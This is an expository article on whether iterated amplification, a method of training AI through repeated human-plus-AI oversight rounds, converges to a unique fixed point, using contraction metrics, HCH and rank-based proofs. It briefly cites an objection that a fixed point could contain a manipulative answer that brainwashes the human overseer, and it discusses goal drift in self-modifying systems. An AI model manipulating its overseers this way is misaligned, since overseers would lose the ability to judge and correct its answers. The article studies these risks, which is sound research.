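# Does iterated amplification have a limit? Fixed points of repeated AI oversight without a contraction metric

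## What is repeated in iterated amplification, and what would a limit be?

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training an AI system on tasks that people can neither carry out nor judge on their own. A person answers questions with the help of several copies of the current system, a new version of the system learns to give those answers directly, and the person repeats the process with copies of the new version. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). Their examples of such tasks include making economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network, where no single person can understand enough of the situation to judge whether a machine has done well.

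Each version helps train the next, so the method has no obvious last step. Its proponents often describe it by the system it would reach if it were repeated forever. Whether such a system exists is a mathematical question about a repeated map, and depends on how the person uses the helpers' answers.

AI developers already run looser loops of this kind. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the older Claude Opus 4.8 screened the new model's training episodes for cheating, and Claude Mythos 5, also older, reviewed the draft assessment of the new model's behaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8. The checkpoint then scored close to the released Opus 4.8 on tests for ten failures such as deception and sycophancy.

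### One round

The current model, called the policy and written X, is a rule that gives an answer, or a probability distribution over answers, to each question. The overseer, H, is the human whose judgement supplies the training signal. In the 2018 version, H receives a question and asks copies of X a fixed number of helpful subquestions, reading each answer before thinking of the next, and then answers the original question. This step is called amplification, and Amplify(X) stands for H and the copies of X working together. In the next step, distillation, X learns by supervised training to predict the answer that Amplify(X) gave. The subquestions are used only to produce training data, and the trained model may reach its answers in a quite different way.

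Iterated amplification has no external check on whether an answer is right. The standard for a good answer lies only in how H splits questions and combines the replies. Christiano and colleagues compare their method with AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by imitating its own play after a deeper search, but AlphaZero could use the rules of the game to determine who won.

One of the tasks in the 2018 paper is small enough to follow by hand. A permutation σ is a rule that shuffles a set of numbers. Let σ send 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 4, and 4 back to 1. The question is where 1 ends up after four applications, written σ⁴(1). H can look up a single application directly. For anything longer H halves the job, using σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), with one extra lookup when the number of applications is odd. Suppose the first policy, X₀, answers "?" to everything. (The real one began with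 random answers.)

In round one, H asks a copy of X₀ for σ²(1), gets "?", and can only answer "?" to the original question, σ⁴(1). But that round's training questions also include σ²(1), which H can answer with two lookups, σ(1) = 3 and σ(3) = 5. So the new policy, X₁, outputs 5 for σ²(1), and in the same way it gets every double and triple application right. In round two, H returns to σ⁴(1), asks a copy of X₁ for σ²(1) and gets 5, asks for σ²(5) and gets 4, and answers 4. After distillation, X₂ outputs 4 for σ⁴(1) without helpers.

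X₂ can handle up to 7 applications of σ, X₃ up to 15, X₄ up to 31, and X₅ up to 63. The longest question in the task has 63 applications, so a sixth round changes nothing. X₅ answers σ⁶³(1) in one step, while H would need a tree of 31 copies working together.

The example assumes that distillation copies the amplified answers perfectly, and that X trains on the subquestions as well as the questions of interest. Christiano and colleagues list the second assumption among their simplifications. If X₁ had not trained on σ²(1), round two would have failed.

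### The round map

F(X) denotes the policy produced by starting from X and applying one amplification followed by one distillation. Repeating this gives the sequence X, F(X), F(F(X)), .... F is an idealisation, because the 2018 program had no separate rounds and instead ran amplification and training in parallel, updating X continually. Training also involves chance, so F(X) is one draw from a range of possible models, and treating F as a map means fixing the random choices in advance.

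A fixed point is a policy that a round leaves unchanged, F(X) = X, such as X₅ in the permutation task. A limit is the policy the sequence settles towards, if there is one. In the permutation task this is also X₅, which the sequence reaches exactly, though in other cases it might only get closer. A cycle is a sequence that repeats itself without settling. If H asks a copy a yes-or-no question and always reports the opposite answer, the policy alternates between "yes" and "no" forever. Drift is continued change with no tendency to return, as when H asks a copy for a report and adds a paragraph to it every round.

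Saying that a process "settles towards" something requires a notion of closeness, which a metric supplies. A metric gives a distance between any two policies that is zero only if they are identical, is the same in both directions, and is never greater than the total distance via a third policy. One example is the share of questions on a fixed list that two policies answer differently. On the 62 questions from σ²(1) to σ⁶³(1), X₀ and X₁ differ on 2, X₁ and X₂ on 4, and the following pairs on 8, 16 and 32, after which successive policies agree on all 62. Under this metric, the distance between successive policies doubles every round until it drops to zero, whereas Banach's theorem, the best-known guarantee of a limit, needs a metric in which every round shrinks distances.

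A partial order ranks policies without measuring how far apart they are, and it may leave some pairs unranked. For instance, we can place X below Y if Y gives the same answer as X wherever X answers something other than "?", while Y may also answer questions that X doesn't. Then X₁ is below X₂, but a policy that answers only questions about double applications and one that answers only questions about triple applications are incomparable.

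### HCH, the intended end point

Proponents hope to approach a system called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) defines it by a thought experiment that Paul Christiano first published in 2016. A person called Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end.

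The machine is defined in terms of itself, so its definition can be written as the equation h = Amplify(h), where h is the unknown policy. This means that h's answer to a question is the answer H gives when h replies to H's subquestions. An equation with the unknown on both sides may have one solution, several or none. For example, among ordinary numbers, x = x/2 + 1 holds only for 2, x = x² holds for 0 and 1, and x = x + 1 has no solution. In the permutation task, the equation for h has exactly one solution, the correct answers, because every question eventually reduces to lookups.

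Richard Kennaway, a commenter on the post, asked how the recursion could ever end, since a perfect simulation of Hugh must ask the machine whenever the real Hugh would. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that this depends on Hugh's strategy. Hugh can get answers back if he answers easy questions and splits hard ones, but if he passes every question on unmodified, the result is an infinite tower in which nobody does any work. In this notation, passing a question on turns the equation into h(Q) = h(Q), which every policy satisfies, so the equation need not have a unique solution.

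HCH also cannot be built in practice. It is a family of ideals, as the commenter Rafael Harth pointed out, with one member for each choice of human and of the time that human gets to think. paulfchristiano therefore added versions that could be built. For a prediction algorithm P, the policy HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. paulfchristiano distinguishes this from P's prediction of HCH. In HCHᴾ the human at every level consults an imperfect predictor, so P's mistakes can enter at every level. HCH is a fixed point of amplification alone, while HCHᴾ is a fixed point of the whole round F, including distillation. The two agree if distillation copies perfectly.

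### Five questions

Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stated the hoped-for result in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). He wrote that the version of the method that trains a model to imitate its own amplified answers "limits to the fixed point" of amplification, namely HCH. A footnote adds that this requires a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, which would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

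These conditions make distillation exact. They do not obviously deliver the rest. "The fixed point" presupposes that there is one and that there is only one, and "limits to" presupposes that repetition gets there, seemingly from any starting model. Whether anybody should want the result is a further matter, and Hubinger does treat it separately, as depending on which humans are in the tree and what policy they follow. That makes five questions:

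1. Does F have a fixed point?
2. If so, is it the only one?
3. Does repetition reach it, or at least come ever closer?
4. From which starting policies?
5. Is the policy at the end any good?

Very small examples are enough to distinguish these. Suppose that policies answer only one question, whether a certain bridge is safe, and that the possible answers are "yes", "no" and "unsure", so there are only three policies. Suppose also that the bridge is safe. In each round, the overseer puts this question to one copy of X and then replies by a set rule, and distillation copies the reply perfectly.

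| Overseer's reply if the copy answers yes / no / unsure | Fixed points | What repetition does |
|---|---|---|
| no / unsure / yes | none | cycles through all three answers |
| no / yes / unsure | unsure | stays at "unsure" from there; otherwise alternates between "yes" and "no" |
| yes / no / no | yes, no | stays at "yes" from there; otherwise ends at "no" |
| unsure / no / no | no | ends at "no" from every start |
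| yes / unsure / yes | yes | ends at "yes" from every start |

The second rule has exactly one fixed point, and repetition reaches it only by starting there. The third rule has two fixed points, "yes" and "no". Each has a basin of attraction, the set of starting policies that lead to it. The basin of "yes" contains only "yes", while the basin of "no" contains "no" and "unsure". So an overseer who starts with an ignorant model, which answers "unsure", ends up judging a safe bridge unsafe, even though the right answer is also a fixed point.

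The fourth rule should worry a reader who hopes for a convergence theorem. Repetition takes every starting point to its single fixed point in at most two rounds, but that fixed point is wrong. The fifth rule is the same map with "yes" and "no" exchanged, and it converges to the truth. Because the two maps have the same shape, we need some knowledge of bridges to tell which one gives the right answer.

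None of the five rules produces drift, because with three policies the sequence must soon return to one it has already visited. Drift requires infinitely many possible policies, as in the example of the report that grows every round. The answer to the first question also depends on what counts as a policy. If X may answer with probabilities, the first rule has a fixed point, which assigns probability one third to each answer, but repetition from any other start still cycles.

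### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on five algorithmic tasks. One was the permutation task, with up to 64 numbers. The others asked a model to evaluate a variable at the end of a chain of assignments, to sum a function over all inputs that match a pattern, to find the distance between two points in a network of one-way links, and to find the label attached to a point's component in a branching graph. The model was a Transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models. A hard-coded algorithm, rather than a human, played H and split the questions. A second network learned to imitate that algorithm so that the program would seldom need to call it.

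The model learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained directly on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposing algorithm per task, whereas direct training took tens of millions of labelled examples. It also used about twice as much computation per question.

Training stayed stable even though the model was learning to imitate an amplified system that improved whenever the model did. The model remained slightly less accurate than that system throughout. Two design choices probably helped keep training stable. The helper copies ran on an average of the model's recent versions, taken over 1,000 training batches, which early trials suggested made training steadier. The problems also grew larger only once the model predicted at least 85 per cent of its current training answers correctly.

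These experiments are good evidence that such a loop can work, but much weaker evidence about when one must work. The researchers wrote decompositions that are valid rules of arithmetic or search, so the correct answers were a fixed point, or close to one, before training began, and anyone could check the model against them. Neither condition holds for a question about economic policy. A hard-coded H also responds to subanswers as its programmers intended, while a human may find a confident wrong subanswer persuasive. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments provide no evidence on whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

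When H halves the number of applications of σ, each subquestion is smaller than the question it came from. Shrinking questions cannot explain the stability in every task, though, because the model also learned a task in which one subquestion is identical to the original. To find the first step on the path from x to y, the algorithm first asks a copy of the model for the first step on that same path. It then compares the reply with a second candidate, which is either another reply to the same question or a random neighbour of x. It discards any candidate that is not next to x and, if both remain, uses questions about distance to choose between them.

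## What does a contraction argument prove, and what does it need?

A contraction argument depends only on how a round changes the distance between two policies. Suppose two laboratories start from different models and run the same rounds with the same overseer. If every round reduces the distance between their policies by at least a fixed proportion, both approach the same final policy. The argument does not require questions to shrink, so it could in principle cover the path-finding task, where one subquestion is the original question again.

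Stefan Banach proved the general theorem in his thesis of 1920. As Cobzaş (2015), in *Fixed points and completeness in metric and in generalized metric spaces*, recounts, others had already used repeated approximation to solve particular equations, and Banach found the right abstract setting for it. For policies, the theorem runs as follows. Suppose that the set of policies is complete under a metric d, and that for some constant c smaller than 1

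d(F(X), F(Y)) ≤ c · d(X, Y) for all policies X and Y.

Then F has exactly one fixed point X\*, and the sequence X, F(X), F(F(X)), ... converges to X\* from every starting policy X.

Completeness means that whenever the policies in a sequence get arbitrarily close to one another, the set contains a policy that they approach. The fractions are not complete, because the sequence 1, 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and so on approaches the square root of 2, which is not a fraction.

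Let s be the distance that the first round moves the policy. The second round moves it at most cs, the third at most c²s, and so on. After n rounds, the total remaining movement is at most cⁿs(1 + c + c² + ...) = cⁿs/(1 − c), which shrinks towards zero. The policies therefore get arbitrarily close to one another, and because the space is complete, they converge to a limit X\*. Applying F to these policies gives policies that approach F(X\*). But these are the same policies one round later, so they also approach X\*, and F(X\*) = X\*. If Y\* is also a fixed point, a round leaves the distance between X\* and Y\* unchanged. Since a round also multiplies that distance by at most c, which is less than 1, the distance must be zero.

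This settles the first four of the five questions: existence, uniqueness, convergence, and convergence from every start. It also gives a rate, because n rounds multiply the distance from X\* by at most cⁿ. The theorem does not establish whether X\* is any good. One overseer in the bridge example turns "yes" into "unsure" and everything else into "no". If "unsure" and "no" are at distance 1, and "yes" is at distance 2 from both, each round at least halves every distance, so the process is a contraction, but it converges to "no", which is the wrong answer.

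The argument also needs the constant c, because a round can bring every pair of policies closer together without having a fixed point. Suppose a policy is just the length x of a report in pages, at least 1, and each round changes x to x + 1/x. Reports of 10 and 11 pages grow to 10.1 and about 11.09 pages, which is slightly closer together, and the same holds for any other pair. But over repeated rounds, every report grows without bound. Cobzaş cites a 1936 result of Nemytskii that the weaker condition is enough if the space is compact, as any finite set of policies is.

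### Errors in each round

Distillation does not copy perfectly in practice. Suppose training always lands within 0.01 of the policy it aims for. If the current policy is at distance r from X\*, the next one is within c·r + 0.01 of X\*. After n rounds starting from X\*, the policy is at most 0.01 × (1 + c + c² + ... + cⁿ⁻¹) away from X\*.

| Factor c | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | After 100 rounds |
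|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.045 | just under 0.05 | just under 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | about 1,380 |

These are worst cases, and errors in different directions may partly cancel, but the value of c still makes a large difference. With c = 0.8, the total deviation stays below 0.05 however many rounds the process runs. The guarantee for c = 1.1 soon becomes too weak to be useful. If the metric never exceeds 1, as with total variation distance, that guarantee rules nothing out after 25 rounds.

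Nobody knows X\* beforehand. Mardare, Panangaden and Plotkin, in *Fixed-Points for Quantitative Equational Logics*, use a version of the bound that does not require it. If a round moves a policy by at most ε, the policy lies within ε/(1 − c) of the fixed point. For a movement of 0.01, this again gives 0.05 when c = 0.8, but it gives 1 when c = 0.99. So a policy that barely changes from one round to the next may still be far from the fixed point, and without knowing c we cannot infer the remaining distance from the size of the change.

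### Goals passed from one AI to the next

In 2013 Ben Goertzel, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) researcher, applied Banach's theorem to a sequence of AI systems, each of which builds the next. He wanted to know when the later systems would still respect the goals the first was built for. Goertzel called the idea totally speculative, and closer to philosophy or poetry in mathematical language than to real mathematics.

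For a goal G and resources C, let agi(G, C) be the goal of creating an AGI that can work out, within those resources, how to achieve G. The result is itself a goal, so the operation can be repeated. Goertzel's main hypothesis was that a moderate change in G produces a smaller change in agi(G, C). He reasoned that general systems generalise well, so an AGI built for one goal should need little alteration to pursue a similar one. If the change shrinks by a constant factor below 1, Banach's theorem gives a single goal G\* with G\* = agi(G\*, C).

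Goertzel conceded that this goal, to find an AGI that can work out how to achieve this very goal, is not very interesting, so he added a second goal, I, which stays the same at every step. The fixed point is then the goal of creating an AGI that can achieve both G\* and I. He concluded that successive AGIs would become more and more alike and would continue to respect the goals they were created for.

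None of the premises has a proof. The argument needs a distance on goals, and Goertzel did not propose one. It is easy to define some distance, such as the number of letters in which two goals differ, but it may not reflect what the goals mean. "Help the patient" and "harm the patient" differ in only three letters. The argument also needs completeness, which by Goertzel's account probably means admitting goals that only an infinitely long program could compute, so real systems could at best approximate G\*. Finally, it needs a factor below 1. The only support for this is the remark about generalisation, which compares a change in a goal with a change in the machine that pursues it, whereas the theorem needs a distance between goals on both sides of the inequality. Goertzel also left open how well each AGI must do its job for the factor to stay below 1.

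Even if all of this holds, the original goal may not survive, because a contraction takes every starting goal, benevolent or malevolent, to the same G\*. Only I and C affect the outcome, because they remain in the map. This would be welcome in iterated amplification, since the limit would depend on the overseer and not on the untrained model. But somebody who hopes to preserve an initial goal wants the limit to depend on that goal.

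In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) turns the contraction hypothesis into an instruction. A self-modifying system receives a "metagoal", a goal about its own goals, which directs it to change its goals in each period by at most c times as much as in the previous one, where c is below 1. If the system always succeeds and the space of possible goals is complete, its goals converge, though possibly to something far from where they started. With c = 0.8 and a first change of size 1, the changes can add up to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ... = 5. Two such systems may also end up with different goals, because the instruction limits each system's changes only relative to its own earlier changes. Goertzel argues that the pressure towards stability would also draw different systems together on average, but this is a further assumption.

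Goertzel's treatment is semi-formal, and he lists several ways it could fail. Noise may push goals apart faster than the metagoal pulls them together, or there may be several stable sets of goals. The distance may also leave out something important, so that the system looks steadily more stable while drifting in a way that nobody measures. In one version, the system can revise the metric itself. Goertzel analyses that case with a second metric that the system cannot change, and assumes that shrinkage under the system's own metric implies shrinkage under the second.

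### A bound for amplification

Iterated amplification is specific enough for us to derive a contraction factor, as follows. The total variation distance between two distributions over answers is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If policy X answers a question "yes" with probability 0.9 and policy Y with probability 0.7, and both otherwise answer "no", the distance between their answers is 0.2. Let D(X, Y) be the least upper bound of this distance over all questions. The set of all policies is complete under D, so we only need to check whether the factor is below 1.

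We assume that distillation is exact, that each copy answers afresh, and that H's behaviour depends only on the question, the replies so far and H's own random choices. We put the same question to two identical overseers, one helped by copies of X and the other by copies of Y, and let both make the same random choices. They therefore ask the same first subquestion. We can pair the two random replies so that they differ with probability at most D(X, Y), by a standard property of total variation distance. If the replies agree, the overseers ask the same next subquestion or give the same answer.

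The final answers can therefore differ only if some pair of replies differed. The chance that this first happens at the i-th subquestion is at most D(X, Y) times the chance that H asks an i-th subquestion at all. Adding these chances up over i gives the expected number of subquestions. Hence

D(Amplify(X), Amplify(Y)) ≤ m · D(X, Y),

where m is the largest expected number of subquestions, over all questions and all policies. Mardare and colleagues do their bookkeeping in the same way: when a function uses one input in several places, its sensitivities in those places add up.

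The bound proves contraction only when m is below 1, and an overseer who meets that condition gets very little help. For example, H could answer one question in five unaided and otherwise ask a single subquestion, so m = 0.8. Every helper does the same, so a complete consultation involves on average 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ... = 5 people, including H, whereas HCH was meant to draw on enormous trees of helpers. The same sum gives the earlier figure of 0.05, which is five answers with an error of up to 0.01 each.

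In the permutation task that Christiano and colleagues used, halving takes two subquestions, so m = 2 and the bound doesn't prove convergence. The process still converges, so a factor above 1 is no evidence against a limit. Successive policies are at distance 1 for five rounds, because at least one answer changes each round, and at distance 0 after that.

But we cannot raise the threshold without knowing more about H. An overseer who passes every question on unchanged asks exactly one subquestion, and then every policy is a fixed point. With more subquestions, errors can grow. Suppose H puts a question to ten copies of a policy and answers "yes" only if they all do. If X always answers "yes" and Y does so 99 per cent of the time, the amplified answers differ by 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.096, nearly ten times the original difference of 0.01.

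Helpers can also correct one another. Suppose H puts a yes-or-no question to three copies and follows the majority. A 10 per cent chance of "no" then falls to 2.8 per cent. But the same rule turns a 55 per cent chance of "yes" into 57.5 per cent and a 45 per cent chance into 42.5 per cent, so policies near an even split move apart. The redundancy that suppresses small errors close to a limit also gives this process two limits, a certain "yes" if the chance of "yes" starts above one half and a certain "no" if it starts below.

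The derivation treats H as fixed. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) mentions that systems may also learn to find good subquestions and combine the replies. Changing the policy would then change the questions as well as the answers, and the bound would need another term.

### Adding reference data

Developers could lower the factor by taking a share α of the training answers from a fixed reference policy R and the rest from Amplify(X). R's share cancels when we compare two policies, so the factor becomes (1 − α)m. This guarantees a contraction when α exceeds 0.5 for m = 2, or 0.9 for m = 10. But at least a share α of the answers at the limit then also comes from R. Amplification is needed mainly when R is unreliable, and in that case most of the answers are no better than R's.

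Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, proved a theorem of this form for a different loop. In each round, a model generates K candidate outputs and a person picks one at random, favoring those with higher reward. The reward is a number that measures how much people like an output. The next model is trained on a mixture in which a share α comes from a fixed reference distribution, such as real data, and the rest are outputs that people picked. Zhao and colleagues distinguish four regimes, according to whether K is finite or infinite and whether there is any reference data.

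| Candidates K | Reference share α | Measure of closeness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| finite or infinite | 0 | Kullback–Leibler divergence | converges, but the limit depends on the first model |
| finite | above (K − 1)/K | total variation distance | contraction with factor K(1 − α), one limit from every start |
| finite | above 0, up to (K − 1)/K | none | convergence is an open question |
| infinite | above 0, under further conditions | Hilbert projective metric | one limit, with an explicit formula |

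The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly one distribution approximates another. It is not a metric, because swapping the two distributions can change its value. Without reference data, all the probability ends up on the outputs with the highest average reward, in the proportions in which the first model produced them, provided it produced them at all. If two outputs have nearly equal average rewards, a tiny change in the rewards can reverse their order and move the limit from always producing one to always producing the other. These two limits are as far apart as possible in total variation distance.

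Enough reference data fixes this. Choosing among K candidates can multiply the total variation distance by at most K, for much the same reason as with K subquestions. Reference data must therefore make up more than half of the training data with two candidates, and more than 90 per cent with ten. Above this threshold, an error of at most η in the rewards shifts the model by at most ηρ/(4(1 − ρ)), where ρ = K(1 − α), however many rounds follow. For K = 2, α = 0.6 and η = 0.1, this bound is 0.1.

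The infinite case is easier than the finite one, even though the threshold (K − 1)/K approaches 1 as K grows. If the reference distribution gives some probability to the best outputs, any positive α is enough, under further conditions that control ratios of probabilities. Zhao and colleagues obtain this result using the Hilbert projective metric, which compares probabilities by their ratios rather than their differences.

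A small example, worked out from their formula, shows why that helps. Suppose there are two outputs, A and B, people give A twice the weight of B, the reference data contain both equally often, and α = 0.1. One round moves a model that produces A with probability 0.05 to about 0.14, and one that starts at 0.10 to about 0.21. The difference grows from 0.05 to 0.08, so the round is not a contraction in total variation distance. But the ratio of the second model's odds of producing A to the first model's falls from 2.1 to 1.7. Both models converge to the same limit, where A has probability about 0.905. The threshold for finite K may also be partly due to the choice of metric, though nobody has shown this.

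That analysis holds people's preferences fixed while the model changes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets preferences respond to the model, and uses a metric that combines the distance between models with the distance between preferences. As before, there is one equilibrium if the reference data damp both feedback loops enough, and without reference data the process collapses to an outcome that depends on where it began.

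### Can we always find a suitable metric?

If a map is not a contraction under one metric, it may be under another, and Czesław Bessaga proved in 1959 that such a metric very often exists. Cobzaş states the theorem in two parts. Let F map a set to itself, and choose any c between 0 and 1. Suppose that each of the maps F, F applied twice, and so on has at most one fixed point. Then there is a metric under which F is a contraction with factor c. If at least one of these maps has a fixed point, the metric can be chosen to be complete.

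The condition on repeated maps rules out cycles. For example, the bridge overseer who swaps "yes" and "no" is not a contraction under any metric, because two rounds return every answer to itself.

Bessaga's theorem constructs a metric without using any existing notion of closeness, and the result can be absurd. On the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, let F fix 0 and send every n from 1 upwards to n + 1. This is the earlier example of drift, with n as the number of paragraphs in the report, except that the overseer now leaves a blank page blank. Let the distance between n and 0 be 2⁻ⁿ for every positive n, and let the distance between two different positive numbers n and m be 2⁻ⁿ + 2⁻ᵐ, the sum of their distances to 0. This is a proper metric. Reports of 3 and 5 paragraphs are 5/32 apart, and a round later they have 4 and 6 paragraphs and are 5/64 apart. Every round halves every distance and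 the set is complete, so Banach's theorem applies and the growing report converges to a blank page under this metric.

If we remove the blank page from the set, the distances still halve, but there is no fixed point because the set is no longer complete. With the blank page included, the proof is correct, but its conclusion is useless to anyone who wants to know what happens to the report. A contraction metric is informative only if policies a small distance apart are alike in some respect we care about, and if we can establish the contraction factor before we know where the process goes.

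*A Converse to Banach's Fixed Point Theorem and its CLS Completeness* (Daskalakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis, 2017) addresses the lack of meaning by starting from a metric d that already matters to the user. It assumes that the set is complete and proper under d, where proper means that closed and bounded subsets are compact. F must be continuous and have a unique fixed point X\*. Applying F repeatedly must converge to X\* under d from every starting point, and must shrink some open region around X\* to X\* as a whole.

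Under these conditions, for every c between 0 and 1 and every positive ε, there is a complete metric that makes F a contraction with factor c and has the same convergent sequences as d. If two policies are within ε of each other under the new metric, then under d they are within 2ε of each other, or at least one of them is within 2ε of X\*. This lets Daskalakis and colleagues calculate how many rounds will bring a policy within a chosen d-distance of X\*. Their theorem does not cover the growing report, which does not converge under the ordinary distance between numbers.

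But the theorem assumes convergence. It establishes that a contraction argument could in principle prove any convergence of this kind, though it doesn't help determine whether a particular process converges. Constructing the metric even involves counting how many rounds a policy needs to come close to X\*.

Zhelinski (2026), in *On Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Fixed Point Convergence*, keeps the original metric and lets the number of rounds vary. Fix a factor k between 0 and 1. In a complete metric space, repeated rounds lead from every start to a single fixed point exactly when two conditions hold. First, for any two different policies, some number of rounds must reduce the distance between them to at most k times what it was. Second, for each policy X, a single number of rounds N must do the same for the distance between X and every later member of its sequence. With perfect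 distillation, the permutation task satisfies both conditions with N = 5, because every starting policy has become X₅ after five rounds. We know this from how H halves the questions, not from the distances.

Daskalakis and colleagues also give an example of a useful special metric. Power iteration finds the direction that a matrix stretches most by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and rescaling it to length 1. Suppose the matrix doubles the horizontal part of a vector and leaves the vertical part alone. Two vectors with slopes 2 and 3 then become vectors with slopes 1 and 1.5. The ordinary distance between the rescaled vectors rises from about 0.14 to about 0.20, but the difference in slope halves, as it does at every step. This metric is useful because slope has a meaning independent of the claim that the method converges, a slope near zero guarantees that the vector is nearly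 horizontal, and one line of algebra proves the halving before anybody runs the method. For amplification, the best candidate for such a metric is based on how many levels of subquestions each question needs.

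## When do the questions themselves determine a single limit?

Counting levels of subquestions only makes sense if the levels run out, and the definition of HCH doesn't guarantee that they do. In a comment on paulfchristiano's post, cousin_it objected that the process behind HCH probably has many fixed points, some of them weird. One might be a "universal answer" that brainwashes the human who reads it into giving the same answer. Another might be an irrational conviction that God exists but that nobody can communicate a proof of it. cousin_it asked whether an approximation to HCH would lead to the right fixed point.

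paulfchristiano agreed that if the questions are not well-founded, the choice of H does not determine HCH, and "there is a class of solutions". If one of them is bad, somebody has to do the work of ruling it out, and paulfchristiano would not count on a method magically finding the right one. Richard Kennaway had suggested a remedy in the same thread. Hugh could resolve to ask the machine only questions that are "smaller", in some well-ordered sense, than the one he is answering.

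### A theorem for ranked questions

Kennaway's remedy is enough for a proof. Give every question a rank, which is one of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and assume two things:

- Every subquestion that H puts to a copy has a lower rank than the question H is answering, whatever replies H has received so far.
- Distillation is exact.

H must then answer questions of rank 0 without any copies, though H may still look up facts. Under these assumptions F has exactly one fixed point X\*. Whatever the starting policy, after n rounds the resulting policy answers every question of rank below n as X\* does.

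To prove this, we first build X\* one rank at a time. At rank 0, X\* gives H's unaided answer. Once X\* has answers for all ranks below r, it answers a question of rank r as H does after hearing those answers. Every reply H needs is already defined, so this defines X\* for every question, and F(X\*) = X\* by construction.

For any starting policy, the policy after n rounds agrees with X\* on all questions of rank below n. The proof is by induction. The claim holds for n = 0 because no question has a rank below 0. Suppose it holds for n, and H is given a question of rank n or less in the next round. H's first subquestion has a rank below n, so the copy replies as X\* would. H's next subquestion is therefore the one H would have asked X\*. The same is true of every later subquestion, so H gives the same final answer. The policy after n + 1 rounds therefore agrees with X\* on all ranks below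 n + 1. If H or the copies answer at random, the same argument shows that the answer probabilities match.

If Y is also a fixed point, n rounds leave it unchanged, so it agrees with X\* on all ranks below n. This holds for every n, so Y = X\*.

In the permutation task of Christiano and colleagues, the rank is the number of times H's helpers must halve the question before lookups are enough to answer it. The table also includes a question with 64 applications of σ, one more than the longest question in the task.

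| Applications of σ | Rank | Correct from round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 to 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 to 15 | 2 | 3 |
| 16 to 31 | 3 | 4 |
| 32 to 63 | 4 | 5 |
| 64 | 5 | 6 |

The first assumption holds even when replies are nonsensical. When H splits a question in half, the second subquestion contains the reply to the first, so a wrong reply leads H to ask about the wrong number. But that subquestion still involves half as many applications as the original question.

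The earlier σ is the loop 1 → 3 → 5 → 2 → 4 → 1. If the starting policy answers "1" to everything, then in each of the first five rounds, when asked for σ⁶⁴(1), H asks for σ³²(1), gets "1", asks the same question again, gets "1" and answers "1". In the sixth round, the copies correctly reply that σ³²(1) is 5 and σ³²(5) is 4, so H gives the right answer, 4. Someone watching only this question would see the same wrong answer five times in a row and might well conclude that the process had settled.

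The theorem also excludes cousin_it's universal answer, unless H would produce it unprompted. H reads no replies at rank 0, so a manipulative answer cannot influence H there. The next round replaces the answers at rank 1 with ones that H bases only on sound replies, and each later round does the same for the next rank.

Exact distillation is the less realistic assumption. If each distillation instead misses its target by at most ε in total variation distance on every question, and H asks at most two subquestions, then the error at rank 0 is at most ε. The error at any higher rank is at most ε plus twice the largest error at the ranks below, which gives a bound of (2ʳ⁺¹ − 1)ε at rank r. At rank 4 the bound is 31ε, one ε for each of the 31 copies in the tree that σ⁶³(1) would need, so errors of 1 per cent may grow to 31 per cent. This bound stays the same however many rounds are run, whereas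 the general bound for two subquestions gets worse every round. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this growth in error from one level to the next. Their amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level than the policy was at the level below, because it needed several correct answers from that lower level.

### A distance based on rank

Ranks provide the contraction metric that total variation distance could not. Let the distance between two policies be 2⁻ʳ, where r is the lowest rank at which they disagree, or 0 if they never disagree. If X and Y agree below rank 3, and Y and Z agree below rank 5, then X and Z agree below rank 3. The distance from X to Z is at most the larger of the other two distances, which is stronger than the triangle inequality. The set of policies is complete under this metric because the policies in any Cauchy sequence eventually agree at each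 rank. A round extends agreement by at least one rank, so it at least halves every distance, and Banach's theorem gives the same unique limit as the induction.

Fitting (1993) applied this distance to logic programs in *Metric Methods*. A logic program is a list of rules that derive some statements from others. Applying all the rules once corresponds to a round, and Fitting's "level mapping" corresponds to the rank. In one of his examples, a position in a game is won if some move leads to a position that is not won for the opponent. The level of a position is the length of its longest continuation, and each pass through the rules extends the analysis by one move. The rule negates a subanswer at every step, but it still has exactly one solution because the level falls with each move.

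Unlike the metric that sends a growing report to a blank page, this one has a meaning we can state beforehand, which is that policies are close if they agree on all the simple questions. This emphasis on simple questions is also a weakness. Two policies that agree below rank 20 but disagree on every question from rank 20 up are less than a millionth apart, even though those may be the questions we wanted amplification for. After imperfect distillation, two policies will usually differ slightly at rank 0, which puts them at the maximum distance of 1.

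We can repair the second defect by combining rank with total variation distance. For each rank r, we divide the largest total variation distance between the policies' answers by 4ʳ, and we define the overall distance as the least upper bound of the results. If H asks at most two subquestions, the difference at any rank after a round is at most twice the largest difference at lower ranks. Each step up in rank adds another factor of 4 to the divisor, so a round multiplies the overall distance by at most 2/4. If H asks at most b subquestions, any base larger than b works in place of 4. So for ranked questions, the expected number of subquestions no longer has to stay below 1.

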